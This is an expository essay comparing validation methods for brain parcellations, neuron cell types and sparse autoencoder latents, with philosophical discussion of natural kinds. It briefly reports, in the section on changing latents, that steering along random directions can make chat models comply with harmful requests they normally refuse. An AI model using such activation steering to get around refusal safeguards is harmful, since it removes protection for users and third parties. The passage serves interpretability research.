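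Neighbouring points of the cortex have similar signals in a brain scan, partly because the scanner and later processing blur them together. This makes almost any compact patch look like a unit. Imagine a strip of cortex without borders, on which the correlation between two points $d$ millimetres apart is $e^{-d/10}$. If we cut the strip every 20 millimetres, the average correlation is 0.57 between points in the same piece and 0.19 between points in adjacent pieces. Someone who saw only these averages would probably conclude that the cuts follow real borders. Pieces of 5 millimetres look even better, with an average correlation of 0.85 inside each piece.

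In their comparison of 34 parcellation methods, Arslan and colleagues measured how uniform the connectivity was inside each region, giving larger regions more weight. They then compared each group map with 1,000 randomly rotated copies, as the newborn study later did. A rotated map has regions of the same size and similar shape, but its borders fall in arbitrary places. A map counted as better than chance if connectivity within its regions was more uniform than in at least 950 of its rotated copies.

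Three atlases based on anatomical landmarks, including Desikan and Destrieux, did no better than their rotated copies, and some did worse. The same was true of three published maps based on connectivity. Maps made with k-means did well, as did the network map by Yeo and colleagues and a 2011 map by Jonathan Power and colleagues. Two other published maps did well, but some of the people scanned to make them may also have been in the test data.

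Some of the failures may have technical causes. Three of the maps that failed existed only as three-dimensional volumes, and converting them to a surface loses some regions and shifts others. A fourth, by Evan Gordon and colleagues, had gaps between its regions that had to be filled before the comparison. That map had one of the best silhouette scores of the published maps, a measure that takes into account how much a region differs from its neighbours.

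How well the random maps did depended on the test.

| Test | What did best | How maps without brain activity did |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the same map from a person's second scan | Regular pieces based only on position, and a spectral method called N-Cuts | One of them was among the winners |
| Uniform connectivity in individuals | k-means | Better than the two atlases based on folds |
| Agreement with a person's activity during tasks | k-means | Better than the two atlases based on folds |
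| Agreement with Brodmann's areas in individuals | Atlases based on folds at their own resolution, N-Cuts and random regions at others | Random regions were among the winners |
| Telling men from women by their connectivity | The Glasser map and one made by hierarchical clustering, both 86% correct | Regular pieces tended to do worse than other maps |

A map based only on position is highly reproducible because positions don't change between scans, so good agreement between two scans is weak evidence that a border follows brain activity. Random regions did well on Brodmann's areas because Arslan and colleagues merged regions that matched the same area before scoring, and many small pieces of similar size can be combined to fit almost any shape. In the last test in the table, which measures usefulness, most maps with more than 150 regions classified more than 70% of people correctly, so a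 researcher who only wants to classify people could use nearly any of them.

Rotation has a weakness too. It moves each region to another part of the cortex, where the signals may be smoother or noisier. In *Evaluating brain parcellations using the distance-controlled boundary coefficient* (2022), Da Zhi, Jörn Diedrichsen and colleagues corrected for smoothness without moving anything. They sorted pairs of points by distance and compared only pairs that were about equally far apart:

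$$\text{DCBC}=\sum_b w_b\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{within}}-\bar r_b^{\,\text{between}}\right)$$

Here $b$ is a range of distances, the two averages are the mean correlations for pairs of points in the same region and in different regions, and the weights $w_b$ add up to 1. On the borderless strip, points 10 millimetres apart have a correlation of 0.37 whether or not a cut separates them, so the score is zero. If a real border lowered correlations across it by 0.1, pairs at that distance on opposite sides would have a correlation of 0.27, and a map with a line there would score above zero.

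Zhi and colleagues tested maps on scans of people doing many tasks, as well as on scans at rest. Common anatomical maps did no better than chance. Maps based on activity at rest did well, sometimes as well as maps the team had derived from the test data. Maps that combined functional and anatomical measurements did clearly worse than those based on function alone. This agrees with the poor fit that Arslan and colleagues found between the Glasser map and individual task activity, even though task activity had helped to define that map. But both studies tested functional borders, so they show that activity often changes somewhere other than at a border in myelin, not that the myelin border is false.

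### Whether cells of one type keep apart

Neurons in the retina can be sorted into types without using gene expression. Cells of one type lie at fairly regular distances from one another, in a pattern called a mosaic, while cells of different types can lie close together. In *Retinal neurons establish mosaic patterning by excluding homotypic somata* (2024), Kozlowski, Hadyniak and Kay found how two types of starburst cell in the mouse retina form mosaics. During development, each cell's branches touch the bodies of neighbouring starburst cells and keep them out of its territory, with the help of a cell-surface molecule called MEGF10. The spacing is therefore evidence about types that comes from how the cells themselves interact.

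Wang, Koch and Sümbül (2024), in *Spatial transcriptomic data reveals pure cell types via the mosaic hypothesis*, looked for the same pattern in the mouse cortex. *Cell Reports* published the final version in 2025. They used an atlas that had measured gene activity in slices of brain, so they knew both the position and the cluster of each cell. For each cluster, they compared the positions of the cell bodies with simulated patterns, using a standard measure of spacing called the L-function:

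$$L(r)=\sqrt{\frac{N(r)}{\pi\lambda}}$$

$N(r)$ is the average number of other cells of the cluster within a distance $r$ of a cell, and $\lambda$ is the number of these cells per unit area. $L(r)$ equals $r$ if the cells are placed at random, and is smaller if fewer cells lie within $r$ of each other than expected by chance. With 100 cells per square millimetre, a random arrangement would give each cell an average of 0.79 neighbours within 50 micrometres. If the average is only 0.4, $L$ is 36 micrometres instead of 50.

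All the inhibitory clusters that Wang and colleagues tested, and a majority of the excitatory ones, showed this avoidance. It disappeared when they merged clusters into the atlas's supertypes and subclasses, partly because merging dilutes the effect. Suppose $k$ equally common types each keep their own members completely apart at short range but ignore the other types. After merging, a cell has $1-1/k$ of the short-range neighbours from the merged group that would be expected by chance. The deficit is 50% for two merged types but only 10% for ten, which is easy to miss in noisy data.

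The disappearance also shows that the physical size of cells can't explain the whole result. Two cell bodies can't occupy the same space, which produces some avoidance in any group of cells. This applies equally to cells of different types, so if it were the full explanation, the merged groups would have shown the same avoidance.

Wang and colleagues propose spacing as a gold standard for the purity of a type. The test can detect a cluster that mixes several types, but not one that is only part of a type. If we label the cells of a perfect mosaic A or B by tossing a coin, no two A cells will be close together, and neither will two B cells, so both groups would pass the test, given enough cells. To detect the split, researchers would have to check whether A cells are also spaced apart from B cells. This limitation matters for an atlas with 5,322 clusters, where too much splitting is at least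 as likely as too much merging.

The result also covers only some of the clusters. Wang and colleagues picked common ones whose cells had reliable labels, because labelling errors can hide or distort the spacing, and so can flattening three-dimensional tissue into slices. A cortical type could also be real without forming a mosaic. Regular spacing lets each type in the retina cover the whole visual field, but it is less obvious why every type in the cortex should need it.

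### A chip whose design is known

Nobody has a complete account of the cortex to check results against, so Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

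An algorithm for finding cell types from wiring grouped the chip's transistors by their connections and positions. It picked out the registers, which are small stores for numbers, as a repeated pattern of circuitry. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the groups reflected the transistors' places in the circuit, and it would have been a mistake to call them types of transistor. The groups also didn't explain how the chip computes anything. The analogy is limited because neurons do differ physically and in the genes they express, but clusters based on neurons' connections could just as well reflect their places in a circuit as differences in type.

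Jonas and Kording also removed each transistor in turn. Removing any one of roughly 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of about as many others had no effect. The remaining transistors, nearly 400, affected some games but not others, so a researcher might have called one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that one game happens to need at that point. The experiment identified parts with a causal effect, but the name would have been wrong and would probably not have held for a fourth game.

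### Plausible latents from a random network

A similar control for SAEs is to train them on a network that has learned nothing. In 2025, Thomas Heap, Tim Lawson and colleagues took Pythia language models of many sizes, up to 6.9 billion weights, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers. They then trained SAEs on the activations and scored automatic descriptions of the latents by how well the descriptions predicted the latents' activity. In many settings, these descriptions scored about as well as those from the trained models, and measures of reconstruction were often similar too.

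This can happen because the random network still receives real text. The word "river" enters it as the same vector every time, and random layers mix that vector with others without making it unrecognizable. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that is active on "river". The label "the word river" then predicts the latent's activity almost perfectly, but it describes the text more than the network, whose random weights encode nothing about rivers.

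Trained and random networks may still have different latents despite this result. Heap and colleagues recommended measuring how abstract the latents are, in addition to scoring their descriptions. A latent that responds to "river", "stream" and "creek" requires a network that has learned what these words have in common, unlike one that responds only to "river". Stability across seeds also distinguishes trained from random networks, since almost no latents were stable when GPT-2's weights were random. Description scores are still somewhat informative within the trained GPT-2, where Gerasimov and colleagues found 4.5 times as many perfect scores among stable latents as among unstable ones.

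Another control randomizes part of the SAE instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Anton Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with either the latents' directions or their patterns of activity held at random values, while the rest of each SAE could still adapt to the real activations.

| Score | Ordinary SAEs | SAEs with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
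| Detecting known concepts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted changes to the network's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These SAEs are the counterpart of a rotated brain map, except that a rotated map isn't adjusted to fit its new position, whereas the parts of these SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues left free were trained on real data. Since an SAE can score nearly as well without learned directions, a good score is little evidence that the learned directions are right. The results don't show that random directions are as informative as learned ones, because the trained parts could have contributed to the scores.

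### Whether a latent beats a simple probe

Researchers can test whether SAEs help with a task even if nobody can say which features a network really has. The natural baseline is a linear probe fitted to labelled examples. Suppose the best SAE latent for detecting French text is right 90% of the time, while a probe on the same activations is right 97% of the time. The latent is clearly related to French, but the activations contain a better direction for detecting it that the SAE did not isolate.

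Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues made this comparison in 2025 on 113 datasets. They chose conditions in which they expected SAEs to help: few examples, wrong labels, very unequal classes, or test data that differed from the training data. Many directions can fit a small dataset, so limiting a probe to a short list of sensible candidates should help. SAEs won on some datasets, but with 113 datasets, some wins will occur by luck. The team therefore used an automatic procedure to select between methods without using the test results. Adding SAEs to the options brought no consistent improvement over ordinary methods alone. In spring 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported that probes detected harmful requests better than SAE latents did, and it gave SAE research a lower priority.

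AxBench, a benchmark from Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, extended the comparison to steering, in which researchers add a direction to the activations to change what the model writes. On two Gemma-2 models, asking for the change in the prompt worked best, and SAEs were not competitive with supervised methods, which use labelled examples. Arad and colleagues replied that researchers had been choosing latents by the texts that activate them, which often poorly predict a latent's effect on the output. When they kept only latents with a clear effect, SAE steering improved two- to threefold and came close to the supervised methods.

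Defenders of SAEs also point out that a probe needs labels. Someone has to think of French before fitting a probe for it, while an SAE can find a concept that nobody was looking for, as with the Supreme Court citations. The comparisons above don't test this ability, but they do show that a list of candidates can be the most convenient one without being the one the network uses. Probes have the same limitation, since they can pick up information in the activations that later layers ignore.

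### Artificial data with known features

Researchers can also make artificial activations from features they have chosen, then check whether an SAE recovers those features, much as Jonas and Kording could check their results against the chip's known design. Korznikov and colleagues did this and found that SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. This can happen if a few common features account for most of the variance, because an SAE that finds those can reconstruct most activations fairly well while missing nearly all the rare ones.

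SAEs found most of the features in two of the artificial tests described earlier, but none of the 200 SAEs in the study of nested features found every feature. The researchers chose how many features there were, how often they occurred and whether some implied others, and these choices differed between the experiments.

So a failure on artificial data is more informative than a success. If an SAE can't find features that are sparse, lie along single directions and add up exactly as the method assumes, we have little reason to expect it to find the less orderly features of a language model. If it does find them, it may still fail on a real network where the assumptions are false. The remaining doubt about the 9% figure is whether the features in a real network are as hard to separate as the artificial ones were.

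### Changing a latent and watching the output

Researchers can test whether a latent matters to the network by changing it. To switch off latent $i$, they subtract its contribution from the activation,

$$h'=h-z_i\,w_i$$

where $z_i$ is its strength and $w_i$ its direction, and then let the remaining layers run. To steer with it, they add a multiple of $w_i$ instead. If the output changes, the change to the activation caused it, because everything else stayed the same.

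These experiments also need random controls, because adding a large enough vector in any direction to a model's activations will change what it writes. Korznikov and colleagues reported in 2025 that steering in random directions can make chat models comply with harmful requests they normally refuse. So a latent that has the same effect is not necessarily a latent for refusal. To count as evidence that it is, the effect would have to be larger or more specific than that of random vectors of the same length.

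The sets being compared should also be about equally active, so Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. A typical unstable latent was active on 0.18% of tokens and a typical stable one on 0.44%. Simply adding up the shares gives 0.72% for four unstable latents, yet switching them off still had much less effect than switching off the stable ones. How seldom unstable latents are active therefore can't explain the difference, though their activations also reached high values less often.

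A latent may still have a role even if switching it off makes no difference. Suppose a model refuses a request when a later layer receives a total of at least 1 from its inputs, and two latents each supply 1. Switching off either one leaves a total of 1, so the model still refuses. It stops refusing only when both are off. An SAE that splits one property over several latents could easily cause this, and testing one latent at a time would then miss all of them.

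*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims by the evidence they need, using refusal as its main example. If some activations are more common when a model refuses, researchers can use them to predict refusals. This doesn't show that the activations affect refusal, because an earlier property of the text might cause both. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they have an effect on the prompts the researchers tried. There may still be other mechanisms of refusal, and the effect may differ on a new kind of attack. A claim about what would have happened on one particular prompt needs still more evidence, because researchers have to know how the rest of the computation would have responded.

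Joshi and colleagues argue that, by this standard, an SAE by itself supports only the claim that its dictionary is a sparse way of rebuilding the training activations. It doesn't show that the dictionary is unique. They compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, one of which is magnetized. The filings look and weigh the same, but they respond differently to a nearby magnet. Similarly, two latents may be active on exactly the same texts and differ only in what happens when someone changes them.

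## Whether the units are discovered or chosen

A cell type, a cortical area or a latent can pass every test described so far without settling whether researchers found a division that already existed or drew one that suited their purposes. The difference matters when two maps disagree. If both are meant to describe the same real borders, at least one is wrong, but if they are conventions, they can differ without either being wrong.

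### Rival views of a good classification

People can sort things in countless ways, but they commonly assume that some classifications are privileged. Philosophers call the categories in these classifications natural kinds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives fundamental particles, chemical elements and biological species as standard examples. A natural kind doesn't have to occur in nature, so an element that exists only because chemists made it can still qualify.

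Realists hold that natural kinds exist regardless of who does the classifying. The strictest realists are essentialists, who think each kind has a small set of properties that all its members share and nothing else has. For example, any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever and however it formed. *Cell types as species* (Doyle, 2022) reports that some biologists have compared cell types with the elements in the periodic table. But an essence would have to be internal to the cell, belong to all members of the type and only to them, and explain what else they have in common. Doyle describes an argument that definitions of cell types fail these tests.

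Realists don't need essences, however. Their best example in the brain is probably the primary visual cortex, V1. *Parcellating Cerebral Cortex* (Van Essen and Glasser, 2018) describes V1 in monkeys as having a unique arrangement of layers and a precise map of the opposite half of the visual field. Its connections and neuronal responses are also distinctive. Anatomists can recognize V1 in different monkeys even though its surface area can be twice as large in one as in another.

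Conventionalists think that people choose the boundaries of a classification for their usefulness. Nominalists, who hold the extreme version of this view, consider types to be human constructs imposed arbitrarily on continuous variation. Conventionalism fits the neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the mouse visual cortex, which vary continuously between three extremes. A conventionalist can accept that these neurons differ but deny that their differences determine where one type ends and another begins. A neuroscientist could divide the neurons into three types or six, depending on how much detail an experiment requires.

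The philosopher Richard Boyd's property-cluster account of kinds lies between essentialism and conventionalism. It holds that the members of a kind share most of a set of properties because a common mechanism keeps those properties together, though no single property has to be present in every member. *Perspectives on defining cell types in the brain* (Mukamel and Ngai, 2019) proposes a definition that fits this account well. It defines a cell type by a self-stabilizing program of gene regulation, in which genes and chemical marks on DNA influence one another so that the cell keeps its pattern of gene expression and restores it after a disturbance. For example, in the medial habenula, a brain region, a single regulatory protein called Brn3 both establishes and maintains the identity of a group of neurons.

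A model of one gene that activates itself shows how such a mechanism can create a border:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{2.5\,x^2}{1+x^2}-x$$

Here $x$ is the gene's activity. The first term on the right side is production, which rises with $x$, and the second is decay. The two balance at 0, 0.5 and 2. Activity below 0.5 falls towards 0, and activity above 0.5 moves towards 2. If a disturbance lowers a cell's activity from 2 to 1, the cell will therefore recover, but if it lowers the activity to 0.4, the cell will switch to the state at 0. The border at 0.5 follows from how the gene works, not from a researcher's choice.

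The model also shows how separate types can look like a continuum. Cells at 0.4 and 0.6 are similar when measured, but they are heading for different states. Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, argue that some continua are artefacts of looking at a single moment. They say such kinds differ in the paths that cells or other systems follow over time. Their examples include cancer, where cells with intermediate properties can be hard to classify at one moment but may be on distinct paths that are difficult to reverse.

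Serpico and Guala accept that other continua are real. The continuum among layer 2/3 neurons would be an artefact of this kind only if the intermediate cells were moving towards separate states, and no result described so far shows that they are. A self-stabilizing system can also have a continuous range of stable states. Mukamel and Ngai cite a group of neurons in the striatum, deep in the brain, that vary continuously in both gene expression and electrical behaviour.

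Pluralists hold that several classifications of the same things can all be right. Slater (2013), in *Cell Types as Natural Kinds*, lists developmental history, structure, function and location as legitimate ways to classify cells. These criteria can conflict. In the spinal cord, a single cell division can produce both a motor neuron and an astrocyte, which isn't a neuron. A family tree of cells would put the two side by side, while a classification by gene expression would put them far apart. Unlike a conventionalist, a pluralist can say that both classifications record facts about the cells and that researchers can make mistakes in either.

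Ludwig (2023), in *From naturalness to materiality*, proposes to stop talking about natural kinds. Philosophers have defined them by mechanisms, by stable clusters of properties, and by usefulness to many different inquirers, and a category can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Suppose a cluster of neurons appears in every dataset, but nobody finds a mechanism that holds its properties together. A neuroscientist can report both facts, and on Ludwig's view, arguing about whether the cluster is natural would add nothing.

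Ludwig suggests speaking of material kinds, which have "restricted malleability". People can choose where to draw boundaries, but the material limits which choices will work. Some philosophers would prefer to broaden the term "natural kind". Marc Ereshefsky and Thomas Reydon count a category as natural if it serves its purpose and does so because of some aspect of the world. Ludwig (2024), in *Philosophy without natural kinds*, replies that this describes many good classifications well but can't be the single definition of a natural kind, since researchers use the term for different purposes.

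### What neuroscientists say about their own units

Brodmann and the Vogts were realists who regarded cortical areas as organs. Van Essen and Glasser are more cautious realists. They call the area a fundamental unit, but only one of many levels of organization. They define it as a region that differs reliably from its neighbours in at least one of function, architecture, connectivity and topographic organization, such as an orderly map of the visual field.

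That definition leaves room for choice. In the second visual area, V2, the part that handles the centre of gaze connects more strongly with the temporal lobe, and the part that handles the edges of the visual field connects more strongly with the parietal lobe. Van Essen and Glasser still count V2 as one area despite this difference in connectivity, presumably because its parts form one map of the visual field. They likewise describe the mouse's main area for touch as one area with seven subareas. Someone else could accept all the same measurements and count seven areas instead.

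Nieuwenhuys and Glasser present their comparison of two maps as a step towards a single "canonical map", though they acknowledge that no universal map exists yet. Other researchers consider it a conjecture that such a map exists, because different properties of the cortex change in different places and people's brains vary. Some are closer to pluralism and treat areas as one of several equally important forms of organization, alongside gradients, networks, layers and columns. Haueis and Margulies (2026) describe such concepts as tools that help researchers pursue various goals, so a surgeon and someone modelling the whole cortex may have good reasons to use different concepts.

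Researchers who study cell types often compare them with species. Biologists have not agreed on what a species is either, and Doyle cites a count of 34 definitions. One response is to separate the concept of a species from the criteria for recognizing one. Most biologists accept that a species is some kind of evolving lineage, but they recognize one by its appearance, habitat or failure to interbreed with others. When a lineage splits, the two branches meet different criteria at different times, and not always in the same order. While they meet only some of the criteria, they are in a "gray zone" where experts disagree about whether they are one species or two.

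Doyle asks whether disagreements about cell types have the same source. Suppose two groups of neurons differ in gene expression and shape but not in electrical behaviour or connections. A researcher who prioritizes gene expression will count two types, and one who prioritizes connections will count one, even though they may agree on every fact about the cells. The comparison helps less with the underlying concept, because biologists have no equally accepted account of what a cell type is. Cells of one type also don't have to form a single branch of the body's cell lineage.

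Neuroscientists have still borrowed practical rules from species taxonomy. They recommend classifying cells by many properties, stating numerical criteria, arranging groups in a hierarchy and treating each group as a hypothesis. Some would give molecular properties temporary priority when the evidence conflicts, mainly because molecular markers are the most useful in practice. That rule is a convention, even for a researcher who hopes to discover real types.

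Mukamel and Ngai combine the two attitudes. They look for a biological basis for types but expect some researchers will always prefer to lump cells together and others to split them, with valid evidence on both sides. They would call a type provisional if it rests on single-cell molecular data alone, and verified once experiments have shown what stabilizes it.

### The argument from instability

A sceptic about cell types, cortical areas or latents can argue as follows:

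1. If the units were real, sound methods would converge on them.
2. Sound methods do not converge.
3. So the units are conventions.

The first premise is false if the methods detect only some of the units. Suppose there are 100 real types, and two methods each have a 60% chance of finding any given one. If the chances are independent, each method will list about 60 types, but the lists will share only about 36. So about 40% of each list will be missing from the other, even though every entry is real. The sceptic could reply that a method is sound only if it finds all the real units, but then nobody could establish the second premise without already knowing those units.

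Methods can also disagree because there is more than one real division. In the hippocampus, the structure of the tissue changes from the inner to the outer side, while its long-range connections change from front to back. A method that measures tissue structure and one that measures connections should therefore draw different borders, even if both are accurate. Nested maps can also differ without contradicting each other. When two laboratories divide a continuum at different points, the divisions are conventional even though the continuum is real.

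These objections do not refute a more modest premise. If separate units exist, methods that measure the same property at the same resolution, with enough data, should find the same ones. The two mouse atlases come fairly close to meeting these conditions, so the poor match between their finest clusters is evidence that many of those clusters are not separate units, though differences between cells and nuclei may explain some of the mismatch. SAEs that differ only in their seeds come even closer to meeting the conditions, so the low overlap between large SAEs is good evidence against assuming that any given latent is a basic unit of the network. It is weaker evidence that the network has no such units, because the training method may be poor at finding them.

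The second premise is too sweeping. Anatomists agree about V1, specialists agree about chandelier cells, and about half of the latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 reappeared in nearly all the other runs. The argument therefore has to be made unit by unit, and it counts only against the units that fail to reappear.

Even when the boundaries between units are conventional, it doesn't follow that they are free choices. Dividing the layer 2/3 continuum into upper, middle and lower types lets a researcher predict roughly where a cell lies, whereas dividing it by the first letter of each cell's barcode predicts nothing about the cells. The biology makes only the first division useful. Conventions can also be stable, like the 300-micrometre width for a column of cortex, so we can't tell from a unit's stability alone whether it is real or arbitrary.

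### The argument from convergence

Realists can turn the reasoning around:

1. Independent methods agree on some units.
2. They would be unlikely to agree if those units did not exist.
3. So those units probably exist.

In mice, for example, researchers long disagreed about whether V1 has a few or many visual areas around it. According to Van Essen and Glasser, three methods settled the question in favour of many: recording which part of the visual field each neuron responds to, tracing connections from V1, and imaging activity in living animals. The tracing study mapped nine areas, which later work largely confirmed, though one map differed slightly.

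Agreement between two methods is much stronger evidence for a border when their errors are independent. Suppose each method reports 80% of real borders and also reports a border in 10% of the places without one. If their errors are independent, both will report 64% of the real borders, but both will report a border in only 1% of the places without one. Agreement then favours a real border by 64 to 1. If the same artefact causes both methods' false reports, they will agree on a border in 10% of the places without one, and the ratio drops to 6.4 to 1. That is slightly worse than the 8 to 1 from a single method, so the second method adds no support.

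Shared biases of this kind do occur. Researchers gave the mouse Pax6 neurons the same wrong label in one dataset after another because they relied on the same marker genes. SAEs trained with different seeds could likewise all merge the same two features, because they share a loss function and usually the training texts.

People can also agree because they want similar things from a classification. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, defines natural kinds as the categories that serve us best and would also serve a wide range of inquirers with other aims and abilities. Franklin-Hall calls the account anti-realist because what counts as a natural kind ultimately depends on what serves inquirers. But the kinds are fairly objective, since they don't depend on the interests of any one group.

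V1 would probably qualify, because anatomists, physiologists and surgeons all have uses for it. But Franklin-Hall's account changes the meaning of the realist's conclusion. V1 would be a natural kind because it is useful to very different inquirers, and their agreement would be evidence of that usefulness, not necessarily of a border that is privileged independently of anyone's purposes. Ludwig discusses research on how cultures classify plants and animals, which gives this idea some support. Distant cultures recognize many of the same groups, but some communities class whales with fish. That grouping can work well for people who fish, although it ignores ancestry.

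Two laboratories can also agree on how to divide a continuum, for example by both splitting an even range at its midpoint. Agreement between methods therefore supports separate units only if the methods agree on something that a continuum would not produce, such as an abrupt change. V1 meets this condition, as do the basket cells and axo-axonic cells of the hippocampus, whose scores formed two separate peaks.

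### Several meanings of "feature"

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a core working assumption of the field is that features are the fundamental components of neural networks. But researchers define "feature" in different ways, and instability means something different under each definition below. Joshi and colleagues collect several of these definitions.

| Definition of a feature | What it means if a new seed gives different latents |
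|---|---|
| A single neuron of the network | The features are the same, because the SAE has no part in the definition |
| A direction along which a property of interest varies | The feature may still exist, but at least one SAE did not isolate it |
| A direction in an SAE's dictionary | The features are different, by definition |
| A part of a circuit that produces some behaviour | Only experiments on the network can show whether the old and new latents play the same part |
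| A subspace of the activations | The features may be the same, if the old and new latents span the same subspaces |
| A hidden factor that generated the data | At least one SAE failed to recover the true factors |

Joshi and colleagues use the subspace definition and treat whether a given subspace means anything as a separate question. The definition in the last row comes from causal representation learning, a field that studies when researchers can recover the hidden causes of their data.

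Arguments go wrong when definitions change partway through. If every direction in a dictionary is a feature, an SAE finds thousands of features by definition. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) starts from a stricter standard. For example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it leaves the network unable to solve addition problems it could solve before.

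The philosophical notion of a representation is similar. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* describes a representation as an internal component whose function is to guide a system's behaviour by carrying information about something outside it. A latent that appears under every seed could fail this test because later layers don't use it, and one that appears in only one run could pass if the other runs missed the component or split it up.

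Researchers also need to separate whether a feature is real from whether it is universal, meaning that other models have it too. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* distinguishes two versions of universality. In the strong version, all models converge on the same basic units of computation. In the weak version, the features depend on the task, the data and the architecture, so only models alike in these respects should develop similar features. A feature that exists in only one network would contradict the strong version but would still be a real part of that network. Retraining an SAE on a single network tests neither version, because only the SAE changes.

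### Canonical units, useful tools or shared spaces

The most ambitious hope for SAEs is that they will find canonical units, a unique and complete set of features that have no smaller parts. In *Position*, the paper on feature consistency, Xiangchen Song, Aashiq Muhamed and colleagues argue that SAEs must first find consistent features across runs. If two runs find different features, at most one of them can have found the unique set. Song and colleagues also point out that consistent latents would let researchers reuse labels instead of relabeling each new SAE from scratch.

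They support this hope with a theorem about sparse dictionaries. Its main condition is that two different codes with at most $k$ active latents never produce the same activation. In symbols, for a dictionary $A$ and any two such codes $f$ and $f'$,

$$Af=Af' \;\Rightarrow\; f=f'$$

The toy dictionary with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) fails this condition at $k=2$, because the codes (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both produce the activation (3, 4). It meets the condition at $k=1$, because its three directions lie on different lines. The theorem guarantees that two dictionaries are identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents, if both meet the condition and perfectly reconstruct the same suitable set of activations with at most $k$ active latents for each activation. An overcomplete dictionary can therefore be unique in principle.

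The theorem offers little reassurance about SAEs of realistic size. For a dictionary of $n$ latents, it guarantees that a suitable set exists with this many activations:

$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

With 16 latents and 3 active at a time, the theorem's guarantee requires 940,800 activations. Fewer can be enough, since top-k SAEs in an artificial test of this size matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 using only 50,000. But for an SAE with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time, the guarantee requires more than $10^{360}$ activations. Real SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly. They may still turn out to be consistent, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

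Consistency would also establish only part of what "canonical" means. Even if every run learned the same latent for Einstein, that latent might still be a compound of smaller units. *Position* acknowledges this by calling consistency a prerequisite for canonical units, to be settled before asking whether the units are complete and whether they can be broken down further.

Other researchers expect less from SAEs. Paulo and Belrose treat the latents as a useful way to divide up activations, and Barez and colleagues advise presenting them as one valid approximate decomposition among several. This resembles constructive empiricism, the view that a scientific theory should predict what we observe but need not describe unobservable things correctly. Someone can use a saved SAE to find unexpected patterns in a model even if another training run would produce different latents.

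Joshi and colleagues distinguish between an explanation that serves its purpose and one that describes what is really there. Their example is BERT, an older language model from Google. A simple probe could read a word's part of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy. But similar probes could learn random labels, and removing the information the part-of-speech probes used barely affected how well BERT predicted words. The probes were useful for labelling words, but their success didn't show that BERT relied on parts of speech.

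Researchers who call a latent "only a tool" still need evidence that it works. A company that uses a latent to detect harmful requests, for example, needs it to work on new kinds of requests. Joshi and colleagues warn that pragmatism can become an excuse for vagueness if researchers test their tools only on easy tasks.

A third possibility is that some subspaces are real parts of the network while the individual latents are only coordinates for them. Two people can describe the same point with different coordinates. Joshi and colleagues provide the philosophical basis for this idea by drawing on structural realism, which holds that science can discover stable relations even when it can't determine the nature of the things related. They themselves remain neutral about which hidden entities exist.

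Linear algebra makes the idea precise. Let the columns of $U$ be directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, and let $R$ be any rotation of them within the space they span. The matrix $P=UU^{\top}$ takes an activation and keeps only the part that lies in this space. Replacing $U$ by $UR$ gives

$$(UR)(UR)^{\top}=U R R^{\top}U^{\top}=UU^{\top}$$

so $P$ stays exactly the same, although every direction may have changed. For a realist about subspaces, two SAEs that differ in this way agree about the network. The unstable latents on GPT-2, which spanned approximately the same space in different runs, fit this view fairly well.

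But a subspace can be too large to be informative. The space of all possible activations is a subspace, and every method will find it. The unstable GPT-2 latents span more than half of the available dimensions, so finding their subspace again is much less impressive than finding the same plane for the days of the week. Realism about subspaces can also miss structure. If most activations in a space lie along a few particular directions, a description that mentions only the space will leave those directions out.

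So both subspaces and latents need evidence of their own. Barez and colleagues suggest three tests for a latent. A latent is necessary for a concept if removing it removes the concept from the model's responses, sufficient if activating it alone produces the corresponding behaviour, and specific if its effects match that concept and no other. If two latents can each trigger a refusal, either one may be sufficient while neither is necessary. Following Ludwig, a researcher could report these results, along with how often each latent reappears under other seeds, without deciding which result makes a latent a real feature.

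## How neuroscience built consensus atlases

An atlas is a published reference classification that lets researchers compare results even when they disagree about which units are real. If two laboratories label their cells with the same atlas, they can check whether cells with the same label changed in both experiments, even if many of the atlas's types later turn out to be arbitrary divisions of a continuum.

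For example, three studies of Alzheimer's disease may have made the same finding, but readers couldn't tell from the names the studies gave the cells. *Annotation Comparison Explorer (ACE)* (Miller, Travaglini and colleagues, 2025) cites these studies, which all found more of certain microglia, the brain's immune cells, in people with the disease. One study called these cells Mic.12 and Mic.13, another called them MG1, and the third called them Micro-PVM_3-SEAAD. The studies had also divided microglia into different numbers of groups (16, three and six).

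An earlier project had labeled cells from 11 Alzheimer's studies using one shared list, and Miller and colleagues linked these labels to the groups each study had defined and the changes it had reported. A group of inhibitory neurons called SST_25 matched cells that had declined in six of the nine studies that included neurons. A related group, SST_1, seemed to decline in only two studies. Those two studies had put nearly all neurons of this family in one group, so a loss of SST_25 cells could explain the apparent decline in SST_1. The comparison works whether or not SST_25 is a natural kind, as long as researchers sort all the cells the same way. It worked less well for non-neuronal cells, possibly because they vary more gradually, which leaves more plausible places to draw a border between groups.

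### Common terms for interneurons

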